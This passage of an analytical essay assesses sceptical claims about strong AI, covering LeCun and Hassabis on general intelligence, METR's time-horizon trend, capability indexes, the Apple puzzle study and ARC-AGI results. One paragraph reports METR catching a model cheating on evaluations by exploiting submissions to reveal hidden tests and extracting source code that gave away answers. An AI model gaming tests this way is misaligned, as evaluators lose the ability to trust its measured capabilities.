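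Their view supports Kelly, but it also limits what sceptics can claim. Neither a high IQ score nor a ridiculous mistake shows whether a machine has broad ability.

They are right that no choice of weights is neutral. But they also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but a much weaker reason to expect that a machine's worst abilities will stay below ours. A machine's abilities could be very uneven and still all exceed ours.

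### LeCun, Hassabis and the free lunch

Kelly's second claim is that no mind is general, including ours. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, argued much the same on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people are terrible at chess compared with computers because we don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. In a longer quotation in Fast Company (2025), he said we seem general to ourselves because we are general across the problems we can imagine, but there are many we can't imagine.

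Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said that although Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

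Both men had in mind the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in several versions in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The version for learning is easy to derive. Suppose an algorithm has to label each of N objects "yes" or "no", and is given the correct labels for m of them. There are 2^(N−m) ways to label the rest, all consistent with the labels it was given. For any unseen object, the right label is "yes" in exactly half of these and "no" in the other half. So whatever the algorithm predicts for unseen objects, it is right half the time on average over all possible problems, the same as a coin toss.

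The theorem has limited force because it counts every possible problem equally, and in nearly all of them the labels follow no pattern. The problems we face do have patterns. Similar mushrooms are usually similarly poisonous, for example, and an algorithm designed around this pattern will beat one that isn't. The theorem also applies to people. A doctor's diagnoses would be no better than guesses if averaged over all possible diseases, including those whose symptoms are unrelated to their causes, but real doctors do far better. Guerzhoy found a similar gap in the proof that human-like AI is intractable, which also relied on problems unlike any in human life.

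Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis in a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confused the two terms and say humans have neither universal intelligence nor the general kind Hassabis described. They argue that even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

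They have the stronger argument here. Kelly made a similar objection to assuming infinite memory and time, and it applies to Hassabis too. With unlimited time, a cheap laptop could also learn almost anything by trying every possible program, but nobody would call it intelligent for that.

Hassabis's point about the 747 is stronger. Human brains evolved to handle a narrow set of problems, yet they can also handle aerodynamics, contract law and organic chemistry. Kelly may be right that our minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, but strong AI requires only enough generality to do everything people do for a living. Hassabis didn't claim that anyone had built it. A month after the exchange, he told an audience at Davos that present systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026).

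The proposal in LeCun's paper is also more ambitious than its attack on AGI suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks we can't do. They don't require it to master all of these at once. But a developer could train a separate copy for each occupation, so AI could outperform people in all of them even if Kelly's prediction that no single entity will outdo us at everything is technically right.

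### Do specialists always win?

Kelly calls it an engineering maxim that specialists beat generalists. He compares general intelligence to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs acceptably and none very well. Goldfeder and colleagues base a version of this argument on energy. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero.

The history of language software doesn't fit the maxim. Developers once built separate systems for separate language tasks. Burnham recalls that when language models took off, training on ordinary web text was enough for them to beat many of these systems at those tasks.

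The energy argument fails here because it relies on the assumption that work on one task doesn't help with another. Suppose that learning any of 50 language tasks takes 100 units of training, 80 of them for things all the tasks need, such as grammar and common facts. Fifty specialists would need 5,000 units. One general model could learn the shared part once, so it would need only 80 + 50 × 20 = 1,080 units to learn all 50 tasks. A developer with 5,000 units available could train the general model more than four times as much, and it might well be better than each of the specialists.

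The maxim is more plausible where tasks have little in common. Goldfeder and colleagues cite DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose designers tailored both the network and the training to predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict those shapes as well. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each one if the tasks compete for the same parameters. People still use specialised chess programs and calculators for similar reasons.

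Many current systems are partly specialised. Some models send each input to a few specialised groups of parameters within one large network. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a success for specialisation, and in engineering terms it is. But Kelly's claim was about what a single mind can do, and a mind with specialised parts is still a single mind. Kelly himself describes human minds as societies of many kinds of thinking.

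General models can also use specialised tools. An assistant that can't multiply large numbers reliably can run a calculator, and one that plays chess poorly can consult a chess program. Kelly expects engineers to combine many kinds of artificial thinking in this way. His prediction about single entities could be right or wrong depending on whether an assistant and its tools count as one entity or several.

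## Whether AI ability is growing exponentially

In 2017 Kelly wrote that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it". He took exponential growth to mean that AI doubles in power at some regular interval, and he said AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. He said only the resources people put into AI were growing exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, which Kelly took as agreement. Kelly repeated the claim about resources in his August 2025 memo on The Technium.

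Five months before he posted it, researchers had published a measure of output that does double at a fairly regular interval.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

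1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the length is 40 minutes.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
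4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Suppose the best fit for some model is α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed on 92 per cent of attempts at 4-minute tasks, 77 per cent at 16 minutes, 50 per cent at 64 minutes, 23 per cent at about 4 hours and 8 per cent at about 17 hours. Its time horizon is therefore 64 minutes. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which for this model is only 13 minutes.

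A horizon of 64 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 64-minute task. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

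### From minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's figures for some leading models. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older models on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
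| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, which works out at a doubling every four and a half months.

METR's estimates of the doubling time range from three months to seven, depending mainly on which models it includes. The original paper gave about seven months for models since 2019. In January 2026 METR put it at 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to a working month of 167 hours. A horizon of 16 hours would have to double 3.4 times to reach that length, which would take about ten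 months at the fast rate and two years at the slow one.

A later starting date leaves fewer models to fit, so the steepest estimates are also the noisiest. If growth has sped up, no single exponential describes the whole period. METR tried other curves on the models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date.

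Errors in the method affect the horizons more than the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. At one doubling every four months, that is less than six weeks of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder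 tasks.

METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and few such tasks remained for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated".

METR (2026) didn't consider its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) relied on just five hard tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

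On 20 November, METR published a new chart in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), based on tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. A forum post from early in the year, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, found the same rate. It predicted that the rate would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) took up a sizable share of developers' computation, but there is no sign of a drop so far.

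### The same progress in points

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, rises in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 125.8 points, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. The leading score rose by about 9 points a year in the 21 months before o1 and by about 14 a year in the 21 months after it. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on an OpenAI post, gives a similar rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

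The acceleration in 2024 may not extend to all AI abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly test programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones.

A steady rise in points is compatible with METR's exponential. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon among the models METR has measured. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year. The table applies this rule to an invented model line that starts at 130 points and an 80 per cent time horizon of 10 minutes. The last column shows each model's predicted success rate on a task that takes a person 10 hours 40 minutes, using the slope from the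 earlier worked example.

| Year | Index | 80% time horizon | Success on the long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes | 10% |
| 1 | 145 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 40% |
| 2 | 160 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 80% |
| 3 | 175 | 85 hours 20 minutes | 96% |

All three columns describe the same progress, which is linear in points and exponential in hours. The success rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens out. It flattens in the third year because the test has become too easy, but someone who saw only the last column might think that AI had stopped improving.

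Something like this happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

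The two scores come from slightly different tests. Tier 4 began with 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced them with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the original set may have lowered the first score, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would have meant solving less than 9 per cent of the others.

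The rise can't be called exponential, though, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. A score of 5 per cent reaches 80 per cent after four doublings and cannot double again. Arguments about exponential progress therefore tend to rely on measures without an upper limit, such as hours.

Another advantage of hours is that they have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. The index has an arbitrary zero, so Kelly's phrase "twice as smart" has no meaning on it. METR's chart can show that one model handles tasks twice as long as another, but the first model may not be twice as smart.

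Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a good vertical axis. To decide whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling, we would need a scale on which each extra unit always meant the same amount of improvement. Existing tests measure things related to ability, but the same gain in score may reflect a larger improvement at some points on the scale than at others.

Nguyen and Fithian found such a stretch in METR's data. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with every doubling of length. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially,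 but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly on tasks longer than those measured so far, so the next few doublings could be unusually easy or hard.

### What the inputs buy

Kelly contrasts exponential inputs with modest outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in computation adds 15 points to the index. If C is the amount of computation, counted so that the first model uses 1 unit, then

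index = 130 + 15 × log₁₀(C)

By the rule of thumb, 15 points make the time horizon eight times as long. Since 10^0.9 is about 8,

80% time horizon ≈ 10 minutes × C^0.9

The second formula is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If developers use ten times as much computation every year, these formulas reproduce the table above, in which the index rises by 15 points and the horizon grows eightfold each year.

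In this example, Kelly is right about how much computation each gain requires. The first 15 points take 9 extra units of computation, the next 15 take 90, and the next 15 take 900. He and Kurzweil were describing this pattern in 2017, when they agreed that exponential effort raises ability only one level at a time. But the inputs are not the only thing growing exponentially. The horizon, or the length of the jobs a machine can handle, grows almost in proportion to the computation, becoming about eight times as long for ten times the input.

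In this example, exponential output also requires exponential input, and nobody can multiply spending by ten every year for long. Kelly could have made more of this warning. Suppose that after year 3, when C is 1,000, developers can afford to add only another 1,000 units each year. The index would rise by 4.5 points in the next year and 2.6 in the year after, instead of 15 each year, and the horizon would no longer double at regular intervals.

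Developers can also get more capability from the same chips. By Kelly's own recent figure, the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. After a year at that rate, developers would need only about 3.5 times the computation to get the effect of ten times as much. Better algorithms are an input too, but their cost doesn't have to grow exponentially.

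The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the rule of thumb still holds, this faster rise in points means that the doubling time in hours has shortened. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle the cause, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

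### Benchmarks and real work

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that the vertical axis of METR's graph makes little sense, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. People recognise a friend's face instantly and need minutes for a long multiplication, but the multiplication was far easier for early computers.

Whether they are right depends on the kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian found that how long a task takes humans predicts AI's success well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But they also cite METR's finding that the two had little connection for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Time horizons therefore provide very little information in those areas.

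METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, often with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons varied widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might have a horizon of a week in programming and minutes in some other job.

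Even in programming, METR's tasks are tidier than most people's work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people post the chart as though it showed AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

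Naam goes further and says the charts overstate what AI can do in real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeds at work their own staff give it. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long.

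A gap of this size matters a lot to anyone deciding what to delegate today, but it isn't evidence against exponential growth. If real-world horizons were always a thirtieth of benchmark horizons, they would double just as often. At one doubling every four months, they would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months.

Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. That would be a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when AI will take over research.

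OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. On a curve with the slope used in the worked example, going from 23 to 46 per cent takes about 1.75 doublings of the horizon. Over seven or eight months, that is one doubling every four or five months, close to METR's rate. The calculation is rough, because the real slope may be different and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, the true gain was larger.

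Differences between kinds of task could reconcile these figures with Naam's. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of requests to write code for running models. If the kind of task matters this much, agents will keep failing at some short tasks even as they get better at long ones. The 80 per cent horizon will then stay low until the weakest areas improve, though the average success rate can rise quickly in the meantime.

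Tests that call for judgment also support the sceptics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index. These results show that AI still falls short in such work, but a single round of tests can't show how fast it is improving.

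### Was Kelly right?

Kelly was right in 2017 that believers could not show him exponential growth in AI's general ability. METR didn't introduce the time horizon until 2025, and its series begins with models from 2019. But Kelly also wrote that AI was "clearly not increasing exponentially", which he could not have known without a metric for intelligence.

The version Kelly posted in August 2025 is harder to defend. He wrote it before METR's paper appeared, but when he published it he added that he thought it still held up. By then METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months for six years. That is exponential growth in output, and later re-analyses have not overturned it.

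Kelly's claim that intelligence isn't growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it" is now false if the length of the programming tasks AI can complete counts as a measure. Nobody has shown that AI's overall intelligence doubles at regular intervals, and nobody could without a scale on which doubling is meaningful. Progress on the Epoch index, the best-known attempt at a general scale, has been roughly linear since late 2024, as Kelly and Kurzweil would have expected.

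However, linear growth doesn't support Kelly's conclusion that "we have time". Suppose a job requires a model that scores 190 points. A model line that scores 160 now and gains 15 points a year will get there in two years. Measured in hours, the same progress is a 64-fold increase in the time horizon, but it still takes two years.

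## Controlled tests of what present systems are said to lack

Capability indexes and time horizons combine many tasks, so they can keep rising while one necessary ability stays missing. Many sceptics now accept that AI is getting better at most of what it already does, but think it lacks something specific that human work requires.

Critics disagree about what present AI systems lack. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks cope with problems like those in their training data but go wrong on unfamiliar ones. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs puzzles for testing machines, thinks present systems are poor at learning a new task from a few examples. Yann LeCun thinks they lack an adequate model of the physical world. Kelly, who divides cognition into three modes, partly agrees with LeCun and adds that AI cannot learn continuously. Unlike Marcus, he thinks AI's reasoning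 from knowledge is already superhuman. On his blog, The Technium, he also lists intuition and "disruptive insight" as missing, which are much harder to test.

A high score on an ordinary test can't show that a machine has the ability being tested. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a 2018 neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. A controlled test would show the network the same lesion with and without the ruler.

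### Reasoning beyond familiar patterns

In Mitchell's example of such a test for reasoning, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The small ones still count, so he has 190. A model that has only learned to use every number in a word problem might subtract the five. According to Mitchell, Apple researchers found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse on variations like this than on the original problems.

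*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much more famous Apple study, tested "reasoning models", which are LLMs that write out a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers distrusted mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the answers in training. For example, people did better on the 2025 edition of one American mathematics contest than on the 2024 edition, but the models did worse, perhaps because the older problems were already on the web.

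Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
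- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

They gave each model 25 attempts at each size, and software checked every move. The models solved the small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. They began to fail at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi, where eight disks take 255 moves. On Checker Jumping they failed at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and on River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11. As the puzzles approached these sizes, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were far from their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference.

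Marcus asked in a blog post whether this was a "knockout blow" for LLMs, though he conceded that many people also fail with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people for comparison.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days and was largely written by Claude. It made three main objections. The first was that models stop early because the answers are so long, and one had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. The second was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right. Lawsen acknowledged that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

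The objection about length doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate, each move takes about 10 tokens (words or fragments of words), so 255 moves need about 2,550, and the models could use up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Stopping early because the list was long would leave it unfinished, but it wouldn't explain why a model put a large disk on a small one.

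Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and the revised version of the Apple study drops them. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the models had mostly failed by the time the puzzle reached three pairs, which is still solvable.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat that held three.

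The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring it back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The player can repeat this round trip 98 times. With room for only three, no such routine exists, and the player has to search for a solution.

### Many small mistakes or one missing ability?

Models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi may collapse because small errors accumulate, rather than because the models fail to reason. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets n moves in a row right with probability p^n. Each extra disk roughly doubles n, so a small, constant error rate produces a sudden drop in the chance of solving the puzzle.

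| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks were labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, as it had in the Apple study, but it followed the curve predicted for an accumulation of small random errors.

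Shojaee and colleagues answered a similar suggestion. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when the researchers switched this randomness off. But a model can make occasional mistakes without any randomness, and it will repeat them whenever it is given the same problem. The result rules out random word choice as the source of the errors, though accumulated errors could still explain the collapse.

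Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that software around the model can correct such mistakes. Their system solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million moves. It asked for one move at a time, in a fresh request, and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

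p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. If p is 99 per cent, the system would have about a 34 per cent chance of finishing it without a mistake with k = 3, and about a 99 per cent chance with k = 4. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers partly because these suggested shared mistakes. Their experiment shows that unreliable execution can be fixed, but the model didn't have to work out a plan, because the researchers had decided in advance how to divide the task into steps.

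Accumulated errors can't explain the failures in River Crossing as easily, because a model that makes around 100 correct moves in one puzzle shouldn't go wrong by the fourth move of another. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models had little to learn from. Their explanation is very close to Marcus's view, and the River Crossing result is the best evidence for it in the study.

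Later models have shown the same weakness as those Apple tested. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy fell abruptly beyond some level of difficulty, often by more than 50 per cent, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They argue that a system that truly reasoned would get worse gradually. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the same p^n, predicts a sharp collapse for any system that sometimes makes mistakes. The formula doesn't explain their other finding, that improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

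Shojaee and colleagues did not let models write programs, because they wanted to test reasoning itself and thought tools could produce right answers without understanding, a point for which they cite the Chinese room. This is a reasonable choice for studying how models think, but it tells us less about strong AI in the sense of ability, since an engineer who had to list 32,767 moves would also write a program.

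The models tested so far therefore remain weak at long, exact sequences without tools. The broader claim that LLMs can't reason about anything unfamiliar is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on original research-level mathematics. A collapse at eight disks also doesn't mean that later models will collapse there. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error per move has even odds of completing 69 moves, and cutting that chance to 0.1 per cent raises the number to 693.

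### Learning a new task quickly

A machine that only does what its developers trained it for will struggle in most jobs, because new problems keep coming up. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence for a similar reason in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. A calculator is extremely capable but can't turn one method into another, whereas a physicist who understands the inverse-square law for gravity can apply the same idea to sound and electricity. They call this doing "more with less" and consider it unproven in LLMs.

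Chollet proposed a test of this ability in 2019. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so high skill doesn't count for much if it took enormous practice. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. A rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, and people need no special knowledge to find it.

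The three versions test different things. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids, but the solver often has to combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on the context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what each button does and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. The AI scores in the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The human average for the first version comes from a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University, who used the harder of that version's two public sets.

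| Version | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% on average | GPT-4o: 5% (2024); OpenAI's o3: 76% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average; at least two people solved every puzzle | o3: 3% (April 2025); GPT-5.2 Pro: 54% (December 2025); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | people can solve every game | best at launch: 0.5% (March 2026); Claude Opus 5: 30% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 63% (September 2026) |

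Each version of the test has stayed difficult for AI systems for less time than the one before. The first stayed difficult for five years, but the best score on the third rose from almost nothing to 63 per cent in under six months.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, carries out its chosen action and controls how much of the earlier game remains available to it. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike. Its Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing the record of the earlier game.

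The record matters because a game can take hundreds of actions. If a model discovers on the first level that a red square opens a door, and the harness later drops that from the record, the model wastes actions rediscovering it. A good system keeps the discovery and discards the rest. Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game, and much of what it lacked on the Standard harness was a good way to keep track of them.

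OpenAI cited the higher figure when it said that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats 62.7 as the figure for comparing models, which is sensible because other companies' models might also improve with software designed for them. But a customer gets the model and its software together, so the higher figure fairly describes what the whole system can do.

Chollet can still reply that a high score doesn't prove efficient learning. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and OpenAI had trained the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested on most of the public training set. That version reached 88 per cent only by using 172 times as much computation. Mitchell reports that in autumn 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was still saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

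ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a saturated test proves little, since somebody may devise a fourth version that is hard for AI. Failing a test has also proved little about what later systems can do. The scores of March 2026 might have suggested that LLM-based systems couldn't learn a new game, but by September they could.

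### Learning on the job

Kelly wrote in February 2026 that ChatGPT forgets every correction by the next conversation. This was too strong, because ChatGPT had been able to save facts about its users since 2024. But saving a fact is different from getting better at a job. There are two different ways to make a model improve after its release.

There are two ways to teach a trained model something new. One is to leave the model unchanged and have the software save notes, such as "this client wants prices in euros", and add them to later requests, like a handbook for a new employee. The other is to change the model's weights, the parameters its developers fixed in training, which is more like practice.

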